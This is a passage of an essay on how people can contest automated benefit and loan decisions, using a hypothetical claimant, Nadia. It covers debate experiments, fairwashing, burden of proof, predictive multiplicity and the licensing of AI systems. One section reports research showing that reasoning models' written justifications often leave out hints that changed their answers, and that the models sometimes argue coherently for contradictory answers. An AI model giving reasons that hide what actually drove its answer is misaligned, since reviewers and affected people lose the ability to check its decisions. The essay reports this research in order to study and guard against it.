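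In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 judges, half of whom distrusted the scientific mainstream, assess claims about COVID-19 with the help of either a debate or a single adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

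*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas the accuracy of those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. One AI judge's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. An institution therefore could not safely save money by letting a cheaper model judge the debate.

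So an opposing argument helps, but not enough to make the reader's judgment reliable. An accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debates were also evenly matched because the same model argued both sides, whereas Nadia would be alone against the authority and its software. If she has no adviser, the reviewer is in much the same position as the judges who heard only one side and gained nothing from it.

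### Accounts that look right and hide something

The participants in these experiments were looking for a wrong answer. It can be even harder to notice when an account that looks good conceals how an institution treats people. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this concealment "fairwashing" in a 2019 paper of that name. Using data on income and on reoffending, they started with an unfair model and had software find short lists of if-then rules that gave nearly the same results but looked fairer.

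Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. The bank looks for a simple list of rules that agrees with the model about 90% of these people, which allows 200 disagreements. If the list refuses 100 of the approved white applicants and accepts 100 of the refused Black applicants, it approves 500 in each group. The bank can then publish the list as a summary of its model and truthfully call it 90% accurate. The 100 Black applicants whom the model refused and the list would accept could expose the trick. But Aïvodji and colleagues also showed how to find, for a particular applicant, a fair-looking list that agrees with the model's decision about her.

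Each lending rule on such a list may be sensible and correctly applied to the applicant who reads it. She could check the list for false facts, omissions or bad inferences about her finances and find none. The false claim is that the list describes what the bank does, and she can't check that without information about the bank's other decisions. The previous section discusses whether she can complain if the rules are sound but were not the real basis for the decision.

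Language models can produce something similar without anybody intending it. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an official might file that text as the justification. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested such texts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The texts that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

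Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the result matters for appeals because the texts seemed to reason openly from the subject matter to the suggested answer. If a note in Nadia's file said that a caseworker suspected her of cheating, the note could influence a model's answer, and the model could still write a page about electricity without mentioning it.

### Checks that do not depend on how an argument reads

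The simplest way for a reviewer to test a justification, even one he finds entirely convincing, is to look up each fact it cites. *Is That Clear?*, a 2026 paper on clarifying questions, reports a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations can make people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources help them reject wrong ones. Explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, and a reviewer needs those questions to learn what the sources leave out.

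Suppose the authority writes that parcels for an M. Keller arrive at Nadia's address. The reviewer can ask for the delivery records and find out who Keller is. These checks would expose an invented fact, however persuasive the letter, but not an omission. The parcels may be real, for example, while the file also contains a landlord's note that Keller was the previous tenant. To find an omission like this, the reviewer needs the whole file and Nadia's own account, as well as the documents the authority chose to cite.

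He can also compare the justification with others, or have an auditor do it, as with Sam's bank loan. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used this method on language models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Either argument might have passed on its own, but they could not both be right. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

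In Nadia's case, the reviewer would identify the principle behind the letter, perhaps that a second name on parcels and high electricity use together are enough to show cohabitation. He would then ask how many claimants with both in their records still receive the supplement. If there are forty, the authority has to explain how Nadia's case differs from theirs. This comparison won't reveal a mistake that the authority makes every time, such as treating all lodgers as partners, because its letters would still be consistent with one another.

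Finally, the reviewer can ask for the best case for the opposite decision, from Nadia's adviser if she has one and otherwise from the software that generated the argument for the refusal. The second argument may include the landlord's note that the first left out. If the software produces an equally good argument for paying Nadia, then the quality of its first argument was no evidence that she has a partner, and the reviewer should look only at the facts on which the two arguments differ.

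A clever argument for the wrong side can also mislead the reviewer. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who accepted mainstream science abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. The authority must show that cohabitation is more likely than not. If the reviewer has checked the facts and still cannot choose between the two cases, the authority has not shown this, so Nadia keeps her supplement and he does not have to decide which case is better written.

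## What a reviewer tests: rule, facts, evidence and authority

A reviewer has to separate the parts of the authority's argument against Nadia before checking it, because each part can fail on its own and each failure needs different proof. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for this in 1958. A claim rests on data. A warrant is the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier states how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal states when it would not.

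In Nadia's case, the claim is that the authority may stop her supplement. The data are that she lives with a partner, the warrant is the cohabitation rule, and the backing is the benefits act. A grace period for new couples could be a rebuttal.

Nadia disputes the data, so the authority needs a second argument to support them. In this second argument, the claim is that she probably lives with a partner, and the data are her electricity use, the second name on the parcels and her two changes of address. The warrant is the model, which amounts to a generalisation that people with such records usually live with a partner. Only evidence about real claimants, such as an audit of past cases, can back that generalisation; the benefits act cannot.

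Nadia could raise several objections without disputing the facts. She might argue that the authority misreads "partner", for example by counting a boyfriend who stays two nights a week. She might rely on an exception, or show that the act reduces the supplement for couples rather than ending it. She might also deny that the authority had the power to decide as it did. If the act reserves such decisions for a named official, the authority cannot stop a payment just because a score is above 0.60, even if the recipient does have a partner. Arguing that the cohabitation rule is itself unjust would be a different kind of challenge.

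Other objections are about the evidence. The meter reading may be wrong, or it may be right and show much less than the authority infers from it.

### What the record has to contain

A reviewer can test these parts only if somebody wrote them down. According to *Record Sufficiency*, a reader with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the result, determine its scope, work it out again and challenge it. The paper lists ten questions, each included because at least one of these tasks would be impossible if the record left it unanswered. The table pairs the questions with answers that the benefits authority could have recorded.

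| What the record must answer | A possible entry in Nadia's file |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | The authority's software flagged that Nadia lives with a partner. |
| 2. Why was this not already settled? | There was no admission or joint tenancy, only indirect signs. |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Electricity use, delivery records and address history. |
| 4. Who or what decided? | The software, on behalf of the benefits office. No official looked at the case. |
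| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | The cohabitation rule. The office treats a score above 0.60 as proof. |
| 6. What is the result, and how long does it last? | The office stops 420 euros a month until Nadia's circumstances change. |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That she committed fraud, or that she had a partner in earlier months. |
| 8. What has to stay true for it to hold? | The entries about her are right and the partner has not moved out. |
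| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored inputs, model version and threshold. |
| 10. Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds? | Before the reviewer, on the facts or the law. |

*Record Sufficiency* matches these answers to Toulmin's layout, with the evidence as data, the rule as warrant and the deciding authority as the source of backing. An automated decision needs a fuller answer to question 5, because the office applied a model as well as a legal rule. The record should name the person who decided that 0.60 was sufficient proof and the evidence that person relied on.

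The office should make the record when it issues the decision, since a reader cannot tell a later one from a rationalisation. The record must also be true, and nobody can establish that from the record alone. To show this, the paper's author changed a dissenting vote to agreement in an invented record of a disputed label. The false version passed all four of the paper's automatic checks. A reviewer who suspects that a record has been falsified in this way needs a source that the authority did not write, such as the electricity supplier's readings.

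An accurate and complete record can help a challenger show that a decision was wrong. In another of the paper's invented cases, the rule was to flag a change to a clinical trial only if it came after patients began to enrol. According to the record, enrolment began after the change, but the system had flagged it anyway. Anyone who applied the rule to the recorded dates could find the mistake.

Institutions often write much less than this. The author examined 25 statements of reasons for restricting content or accounts, each from a different online platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the platform's rule. One platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with the French word for "empty". A language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades, so the count of 18 is approximate.

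### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

Explanations of a model show at most that it makes errors in some cases similar to the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can show that a decision fails to meet the decision-maker's own standards: wrong inputs, relevant evidence that the model wasn't given, and disagreement between equally good models.

Wrong inputs are the simplest. Suppose a person proves that her true record is x and not x̃, the one on file. The institution runs the model again on x, and the decision changes:

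d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if rerunning the model on the corrected record changes the decision, the original decision was epistemically incorrect, assuming the model decides correctly whenever its inputs are true. This is a big assumption, which they defend by pointing out that an institution that denied it would be casting doubt on its own model. A rerun is therefore a strong argument against the institution. It is weaker evidence about the person, because a model that was wrong about many people before may also be wrong on the corrected record.

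The new entry also has to correct an error. If the field is meant to hold the total on Nadia's electricity meter, and the original entry matches the meter, a lower number would be false. In that case, the medical equipment is a fact missing from the model's input. If the field is meant to hold ordinary household use, the electricity used by the equipment does not belong there, and subtracting it corrects an error.

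Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information overruling evidence. Let X be the features the model uses and E the new information. E overrules the decision if

d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

that is, if the correct decision given the old features differs from the correct decision given the old and new ones together. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of her essay. The principle behind this, which they take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

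They also offer a proof that using more evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, even when the original model is as good as its features allow. The proof holds for a threshold of one half but not for every threshold. Suppose 200 claimants have identical records, 124 of them (62%) live with a partner, and the authority stops a payment when the probability of a partner is above 0.60. It stops all 200 payments and is wrong 76 times. New evidence divides the claimants into two groups of 100, with 59 partners in the first and 65 in the second. The authority now pays everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so it makes 59 + 35 = 94 mistakes.

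This is not a reason to refuse to hear the new evidence, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if wrongly stopping a payment is one and a half times as bad as wrongly making one. With the mistakes weighted that way, the total harm falls slightly, from 114 to 111.5, and the number of people who wrongly lose their supplement falls from 76 to 35.

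An institution rarely has a model that includes the new evidence, so nobody can calculate d_{X,E}. The person has to argue how much difference her evidence makes, and somebody has to judge the argument.

### Disagreement between equally good models

Developers make many choices when they train a model. Some reflect knowledge of the subject, while others are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Different choices would have produced other models that perform about as well overall but disagree about particular people. This disagreement is predictive multiplicity. To measure it for one person, Freiesleben and colleagues train a set of models by the same process, drawing the choices at random, and count how the models decide her case:

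θ̂ = min(share of models that decide 1, share of models that decide 0)

If 13 of 20 models would stop Nadia's supplement and 7 would not, θ̂ is the smaller of 0.65 and 0.35, which is 0.35. It can never exceed 0.5. The hat marks an estimate of θ, the same quantity for all the models that the process could produce. Freiesleben and colleagues then prove a lower bound on error:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ θ

Of the models, 65% would stop the payment and 35% would continue it. Only one of these decisions can be correct, so at least 35% of the models are wrong about Nadia.

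The probability in this formula applies to a model drawn at random from the equally good ones. Before the authority chose its model, it had at least a 35% chance of choosing one that would decide Nadia's case wrongly. The model it chose is among the 13 that stop the payment. If stopping is correct, only the 7 models that continue the payment are wrong, but if continuing is correct, all 13 are wrong, including the authority's. The theorem gives no way to tell which is correct, so it does not show that the decision about Nadia has a 35% chance of being wrong, or even at least that chance.

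The split shows that the authority's data and methods did not determine the outcome of her case. With a different random seed, she might have kept her supplement. The authority may have a good reason to prefer its own model to the other 19. If so, the bound no longer applies, but the authority has to state the reason.

A low value is only weak evidence that a decision is correct, because twenty models trained on the same faulty inspection reports may all give the same wrong answer. Small sets also tend to understate disagreement. If half of all possible models would stop a payment, sets of 20 would give an average estimate of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the person's record is accurate.

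Whoever picks the models could manipulate the result. An authority could pick models that agree with its own, and a challenger could search for ones that favour her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random and without regard to the person's record.

### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

They count all three kinds of evidence as possible grounds for reversal. Huang and Grote's distinction between a trigger standard and an overturn standard suits multiplicity better. Information meets the trigger standard if it is enough to start a review, which they take to require a serious possibility of error. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. How strict each standard is depends on the law or practice in question.

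Multiplicity of 0.35 easily meets the trigger standard, because the authority's choice of model may have decided the case, but it should not meet the overturn standard by itself. Freiesleben and colleagues reason that when models are equally good, the authority has no basis for following one over another. But that reasoning applies to approvals too. If a 13 to 7 split were enough to reverse a refusal, the authority could use a 7 to 13 split to stop payments to people its own model had cleared. A close split is a reason to get better evidence about the person, and until someone has that evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

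### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when a fact remains unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that some legal systems divide it into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. The first requires a party to bring evidence forward, and the second requires a party to convince the reviewer. Each side usually has to prove its own claims, but the law makes exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers.

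Huang and Grote expect the institution to defend its model in general, but they leave the decision subject to find the error in her own case. She can hardly do that if the institution holds the records. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a Catch-22 in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, because a challenger has to justify her request for access with information she could get only through access.

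One study looked at 24 American proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court did order it. Most challengers have no similar program to cite, but the defence in *Pickett* could point to FST, whose code had come out in earlier litigation. An audit of that code had revealed that FST left out certain data, which turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the published description of the method.

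*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveyed 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. This gap is weak evidence of how much access would have helped the challengers who lost, because those with strong cases may be more likely to obtain access. Stewart also coded borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly measured the strength of the case. One person did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still open. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success.

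*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would shift the burden of proof to decision-makers that risk doing serious harm, requiring them to show that they paid enough attention to the individual, the harm and the uncertainty. The paper discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk assessment that used a secret method. One reply to his challenge was that he could have denied or explained the information behind the score. The paper objects that he would have had to verify the training data to do so.

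Giving the burden of production to whoever has the evidence would be fairer. Nadia knows why she uses so much electricity, so the reviewer may reasonably ask her. The authority has the model, the inputs and the past cases, so it should produce them once she has met the trigger standard. If it has overwritten the model that decided her case, the reviewer should treat the score as unproven, because otherwise the authority would benefit from losing its records.

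The obvious objection is the burden on the authority, which would have to store old versions of its model and answer some appeals that turn out to be hopeless. The trigger standard keeps out the most baseless complaints, but it has to stay low enough for a person who has not yet seen the records to meet.

The rule determines who bears the burden of persuasion. In Nadia's case the authority bears it, so she does not have to prove that she lives alone. But a loan applicant may have to persuade the bank that she will repay.

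### Nadia's appeal

Suppose the reviewer can decide the case afresh and only the facts are in dispute. The act allows the office to use software to stop payments, no exception applies, and everyone agrees that a brother is not a partner.

Nadia tells the reviewer that the electricity feeds a home dialysis machine and that the parcels are her brother's. She brings a letter from her hospital stating how much power the machine uses, and proof that her brother lives elsewhere. This gives the reviewer specific, checkable reasons to think the authority misjudged her, which is more than enough for a review.

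He checks the authority's manual, which defines the two fields in her record as ordinary household electricity use and the presence of an unrelated adult. Both entries are therefore wrong. The authority corrects them, changes nothing else and reruns the same model. Nadia's score falls from 0.71 to 0.38.

This finding is enough to reverse the decision, because the score was the authority's only proof. The model now puts the probability of a partner well below one half, and if the authority disowns the model, it has no evidence left. The reviewer only has to find that the authority has not shown that Nadia lives with a partner. He does not have to find that she lives alone, and a score of 0.38 would be poor proof of that. If a neighbour had also stated that a man lived with her, the rerun would not have been enough, and the reviewer would have had to weigh the statement.

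The authority has also audited 200 past cases with scores between 0.65 and 0.75. If the scores were accurate, about 140 of those claimants would have had a partner at home, but inspectors confirmed cohabitation in only 88 cases (44%). This undermines the generalisation that connects the score to cohabitation. Even if every entry about Nadia had been right, a score of 0.71 would not have shown that she more likely than not had a partner. The audit would therefore also be enough to reverse the decision if the authority had no other proof.

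The authority could challenge the audit. Inspectors may have missed some couples, and 13 more among the 112 unconfirmed cases would bring the total to 101, just over half. Even without such errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 51% because of sampling error. If the auditors looked only at people who had appealed, their sample would contain a disproportionate number of mistakes. These objections are fair, but they show at most that the true rate might be above one half, and the authority has to show that it actually is.

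The audit is a fallback argument for Nadia, because her corrected score takes her out of the group the auditors examined. It is more useful to claimants who scored 0.71 and cannot cite a dialysis machine to have their score corrected.

The split among the 20 models, by contrast, would only have been a reason to review Nadia's case, which would have helped her before she knew what was in her record. Once the reviewer has the corrected entries, the figure of 0.35 is out of date, because all 20 models used the wrong entries. He would have to rerun every model to get a reliable new figure, which he does not need.

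### If the audit had confirmed 71%

Suppose the inspectors had confirmed cohabitation in 142 of the 200 cases, or 71%. Nadia would still win because of the wrong entries. But when the authority stopped her payment, it knew nothing about the dialysis machine or her brother. It had an accurate statistic about people with similar records, and the law required only that cohabitation be more likely than not. Whether the statistic was enough is a hard question.

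In a well-known example from 1977 by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The probability that a given spectator did not pay is 0.501. If any probability above 0.5 met the "more likely than not" standard, the organisers could sue all thousand and win every time, including against the 499 who paid. Few people accept this result, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

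Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, review several answers, mostly with criminal trials in mind. David Enoch and colleagues think that good evidence would probably have been different if the facts had been different. The crowd figures at the rodeo would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Martin Smith asks whether, given the evidence, it would need explaining if the conclusion were false. If a neighbour swears that a man has lived with Nadia for a year and there is no such man, the neighbour must have lied or been mistaken. If 71% of similar claimants have partners and Nadia does not, there is nothing to explain, because 29 in every 100 do not. For Georgi Gardiner and Sarah Moss, evidence has to rule out the relevant alternatives. The 71% figure does not rule out that the parcels are a brother's.

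Di Bello and colleagues reject all use of criminal profiles as proof of guilt, on probabilistic grounds. They argue that a profile supports only the generic hypothesis that the suspect commits some burglary at some time. If people with earlier convictions commit 80% of burglaries but make up 1% of the population, learning that a suspect has such a conviction seems to multiply the odds of his guilt by 80, but the figures for the particular burglary may differ. In their illustration, earlier offenders commit 74% of all burglaries but only 40% of those in wealthy areas by day.

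Their own numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. A ratio of 40% to 1% still multiplies the odds by 40. The illustration shows that a profile's strength is uncertain, which is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a profile is worthless.

The argument is weaker still against the benefits authority. A burglary is one event, whereas the audit measured whether claimants live with a partner, which is what the authority has to show about Nadia. The point about averages also applies here. Suppose 20 of the 200 claimants had medical equipment at home, and only 4 of those had a partner, compared with 138 of the other 180. The overall rate is 71%, but the relevant rate for Nadia is 20%. The authority wrongly used the overall rate because it did not know about her machine.

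What went into the score also matters. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) applies a distinction between diagnostic and predictive evidence to algorithms. High electricity use and a second name on parcels are diagnostic, since they are traces that a second resident tends to leave. Youth would be predictive if young claimants found partners more often. People are less uneasy about relying on diagnostic evidence, according to the paper. One claimant might score 0.71 mainly because of traces in her home, and another might get the same score mainly because of her age. The case against the first claimant is stronger, because living alone would normally have left different traces. A faithful list of how much each factor contributed to the score would help a reviewer distinguish the two cases.

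Frederick Schauer replies to all such worries that every kind of evidence relies on generalisations. A neighbour's statement carries weight only because neighbours are usually right about who lives next door. Di Bello and colleagues agree. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) adds that if judging people by generalisations were always wrong, no algorithmic decision could be acceptable. One view the paper considers is that who is misjudged, and how many, should be weighed against the cost of greater accuracy.

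That comparison weakens the authority's case. If it stops the supplement of 100 claimants and is right about 71 of them, it wrongly withholds 29 payments, or 12,180 euros a month. If a home visit costs 100 euros, visiting all 100 claimants would have a one-time cost of 10,000 euros. A letter asking who else receives parcels at the address would cost almost nothing. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) cites Benjamin Eidelson for the similar idea that decision-makers can fail to treat people as individuals if they rely too heavily on statistics when a more accurate assessment is reasonably available, though the duty to look further has limits.

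So even if the 71% was accurate, it justified asking Nadia about her household but not stopping her supplement without asking. Her answer could have changed the result, and asking would have taken little effort. If she had received the letter and had time to reply but said nothing, the authority would have had evidence beyond the statistic, since most people with an innocent explanation would give it. It could then have stopped the payment, subject to appeal, but it would still have needed to be careful because Nadia was on dialysis and may have been too ill to answer her post.

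A lender is in a different position because it can check an applicant's income and debts, but not whether the applicant will default. Once it has gathered the evidence it reasonably can, a statistic about similar borrowers may be the best evidence anyone could have. An applicant who then disputes the refusal is challenging the lender's rule about how much risk to accept.

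## Justifying one decision and justifying the rule or system behind it

A bank can calculate an applicant's risk and apply its threshold correctly, and still be wrong to refuse the loan because the threshold is too strict. Any automated decision can result from correctly applying a bad rule or a model that predicts the wrong thing. A person who objects therefore has to work out what she is objecting to. Nadia could challenge four different things.

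| What Nadia challenges | Her complaint | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The single decision | I live alone. | Evidence about her household |
| The rule or threshold | A score above 0.60 should not be enough to stop a payment. | The benefits act, and the harm each kind of mistake does |
| The model and its target | It predicts what inspectors write down, not who has a partner. | How the authority defined and tested the target |
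| The choice to automate | No software should stop a payment before an official has spoken to the claimant. | The law on who may decide, and a comparison with other ways of deciding |

She could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. If she does live with a partner, stopping her supplement may have been correct even though 0.60 is a poor threshold. If she shows that she lives alone, the authority has to resume only her payment, whereas if she shows that the threshold should be 0.80, it has to reconsider everyone it cut off with a score between 0.60 and 0.80.

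Improving the model would not answer an objection to automation itself. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) opposes uses of AI that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It accepts other uses of AI, even in high-risk decisions, as long as somebody can explain the decision. On that view, the authority could perhaps use its model to choose which households to visit, but not to stop payments.

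### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The best-known case of a bad target is the health-care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It chose patients by predicted cost and so underestimated Black patients' needs, because the American health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose such a programme admits patients with predicted costs above 10,000 dollars a year. Two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. The model correctly predicts costs of 12,000 dollars for the white patient and 8,000 for the Black patient, who finds it harder to get appointments, so the programme admits only the white patient. If its aim is to help the people who most need care, it has no justification for treating the two differently, although the model made no error. If its aim is only to save money, predicted cost is a more plausible basis for admission,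 and a critic has to challenge the aim.

The rejected patient could not discover any of this from his own file. It lists his illnesses correctly, the prediction is accurate, and 8,000 is less than 10,000. The tests that Freiesleben and colleagues propose for a single decision would not help him. His inputs are correct, further evidence about his future costs would confirm the prediction, and other good models of cost would probably make a similar one. He would need to know how ill other patients with his score are, and he would need data on many of them, because any two patients can differ for many reasons.

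Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that many concerns about bias become visible only when someone analyses a system's decisions together. Their example is American mortgage lending, where discrimination claims became easier to win after a 1975 law made lenders disclose applications and their outcomes.

Looking at one decision can also raise unfounded suspicion. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, point out that a lender may use race to make its predictions fairer, for example by evening out error rates between groups. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she had been of another race may suspect discrimination, even though the lender was trying to prevent it.

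### Publishing what a system is for

Loi and his co-authors want institutions to publish enough about a system's design for the public to judge whether its decisions are justified. They call this design publicity, and it has four parts. Value transparency means stating the system's goal, why the goal is worth pursuing, and what moral limits apply. Translation transparency means stating how the designers turned the goal and limits into something measurable. Performance transparency means reporting how well the system does by those measures, how its makers tested it, and what data they used. Consistency transparency means proving that the institution applies the same algorithm to everyone.

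Their main example is a stadium that considers face recognition at its gates. The owners state that the goal is to prevent a terrorist attack without treating visitors unfairly or disrupting matches too much. The vendor discloses that the system compares visitors' faces with a database of terrorists, and that it treats letting a terrorist in and turning an innocent fan away as equally bad. The vendor defines fairness as each mistake having the same rate across race and gender groups. It then publishes the actual rates, what it knows about biases in the training pictures, how confident their labellers were, and the conditions in which the system works best, such as good lighting.

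Each of these disclosures gives critics something to challenge. If wrongly admitting a visitor counts the same as wrongly refusing one, the best system is the one with the highest share of correct decisions. When one visitor in 50,000 is a terrorist, a gate that admits everybody is 99.998% correct by that measure. A security expert could object to weighting the two mistakes equally without knowing how the model works.

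The health-care programme would have had to declare that it aimed to help the sickest patients and measured sickness by predicted cost. Readers could then have asked whether cost was a good measure. Performance figures alone might have misled them, because a model can predict costs equally well for Black and white patients and still underestimate Black patients' needs.

Loi and colleagues hold that an institution has to declare its choices so that the public can debate them and have them revised, but they don't expect it to persuade everyone. If it does not declare how it translated its values, or gives no reason to accept the translation, they regard its decisions as not even provisionally justified.

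They go further and conclude that if a system's design is justified and the institution applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They take this from John Rawls, who argued that if economic institutions are just and people run them impartially, the resulting shares are just, whatever they are. Someone who accepts the system but wants an exception for herself is asking for something unfair. In their example, a hospital allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, and the person in charge skips the lottery for the head physician's son.

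The argument works for the lottery because there is no fact about who ought to win it, but whether Nadia lives with a partner is a fact that no procedure can change. Rawls himself treated criminal trials separately because a properly run trial can still convict an innocent person. A fair trial may justify the court in convicting on the evidence it had, but it does not justify keeping someone in prison after new evidence has cleared him. Similarly, a well-designed system might justify the authority's first decision about Nadia, but not a refusal to hear about her dialysis machine. Hearing her is consistent if every claimant can have a hearing. Loi and colleagues fear that granting an exception to everyone who wants one would defeat the system's goals, but correcting mistakes serves those goals.

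Loi and colleagues' demand for consistency applies more strongly to models that change. An institution that retrains its model may refuse someone in March whom it would have approved in February. Loi and colleagues want institutions to announce such changes in high-stakes systems and to justify them by a considerable improvement in performance. They cite work by Kroll and colleagues suggesting that an institution can use software to prove it followed the same rules throughout, even if nobody can read the rules.

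### Justification as a condition of use

An institution that publishes its system's design can still use a bad system until critics prevail. *"Just" Algorithms* (Malgieri, 2021) proposes a justification statement, in which the institution proves that its system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful. The statement can draw on the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, and it must address each of the regulation's data protection principles.

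Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describe what justifying a system would involve. An employer that selects job applicants automatically would have to show that it uses only data relevant to finding the best candidate, which excludes marital status and religion. It would also have to show that the data are correct and up to date, that the algorithm is fit for its purpose and respects applicants' reasonable expectations, and that people can effectively contest the results. The justification should also state whether the algorithm was originally built for another purpose. For example, a hospital that used an insurer's cost model to choose patients for extra care would have to justify that change.

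Malgieri and Pasquale would require such a justification for a licence. A provider could not sell its system until it had proved that the system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They think that regulators who wait for harm face a difficult choice, because people may already rely on the system by then. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale consider the bans warranted but say that the bans distressed many people who had come to rely on the systems.

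Regulators can also use licences to allow good uses of a system and block bad ones. Researchers found that people who searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. A regulator could license health-care providers to use this finding for early diagnosis and refuse a licence to companies that would use it to discriminate.

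Malgieri and Pasquale are less clear about which systems would need a licence. They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps systems that affect more than a million people, but also write that justification should extend to all AI systems. They admit that size is an imperfect guide, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm.

They want the justification, or at least a summary, to be public, and they criticised the EU's draft AI Act for keeping the corresponding documents confidential. Publication matters for appeals because a person can't dispute a justification she hasn't seen. They accept that a company may get a licence and then abandon its promises, so they would add audits and licence renewals.

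A licence could even harm decision subjects if reviewers gave it too much weight. Like a good track record, it would give reviewers reason to trust a model's scores in general, but no evidence about Nadia's household.

### Reasons for regulators and reasons for individuals

Gillis and Simons think institutions should justify their design choices mainly to regulators. They define accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone who can impose sanctions if the justification is inadequate. An individual who receives an explanation of a model usually has neither the expertise to assess it nor the power to impose sanctions.

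They compare such an explanation to a report on a car crash. A wheel comes off your car, and the investigator describes the forces on the wheel and the molecular structure of the bodywork. The report may be true, but you want Ford, which serviced the car a month earlier, to justify why the wheel came off. Similarly, Facebook could build a tool that showed users how their feeds would change if they were of another race or lived in another state. Users might feel that Facebook had explained itself, although it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement.

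A regulator would ask the company about its goals, the policies that constrain the system, the outcome the model predicts, the training data and who labelled them, the features the model includes or leaves out, and how human discretion affects the results. The company would have to give reasons for each answer. In the health-care case, asking about the predicted outcome would have revealed the problem.

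Huang and Grote propose a similar division of labour for showing that a model is reliable. Experts test and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that this work is done and meets proper standards, much as laypeople rely on scientific institutions. But Huang and Grote do not want institutional checks to replace individual challenges, because they think that would take away people's agency.

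Others, such as Dishaw in "The right to justification" (2025), insist on reasons for the particular decision. In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. If they are right, a regulator's approval of the model cannot fulfil the authority's duty to Nadia, just as a school's good inspection report does not show that a teacher marked one pupil's exam fairly.

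Each side is right, one about challenging a system and the other about challenging a single decision. A regulator with 100,000 patient records could find the fault in the health-care programme. Nadia can't find out whether the model has a bad target, but she can tell a reviewer about her dialysis machine, which the regulator would never learn about. Gillis and Simons rely on evidence that people struggle to understand disclosures and to act on them. That is a good reason not to make individuals responsible for auditing models, but a much weaker reason to deny Nadia the grounds for the decision about her, because she doesn't have to understand the model to say that the parcels are her brother's.

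The two kinds of challenge can also support each other. If a regulator finds that a model has the wrong target, people should be able to cite this finding in their own appeals. A reviewer hearing the rejected patient's case could then disregard the cost prediction and look at how ill the patient is. The reviewer probably could not order the programme to change its target, but could report the problem to someone who can.

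### Cost and double standards

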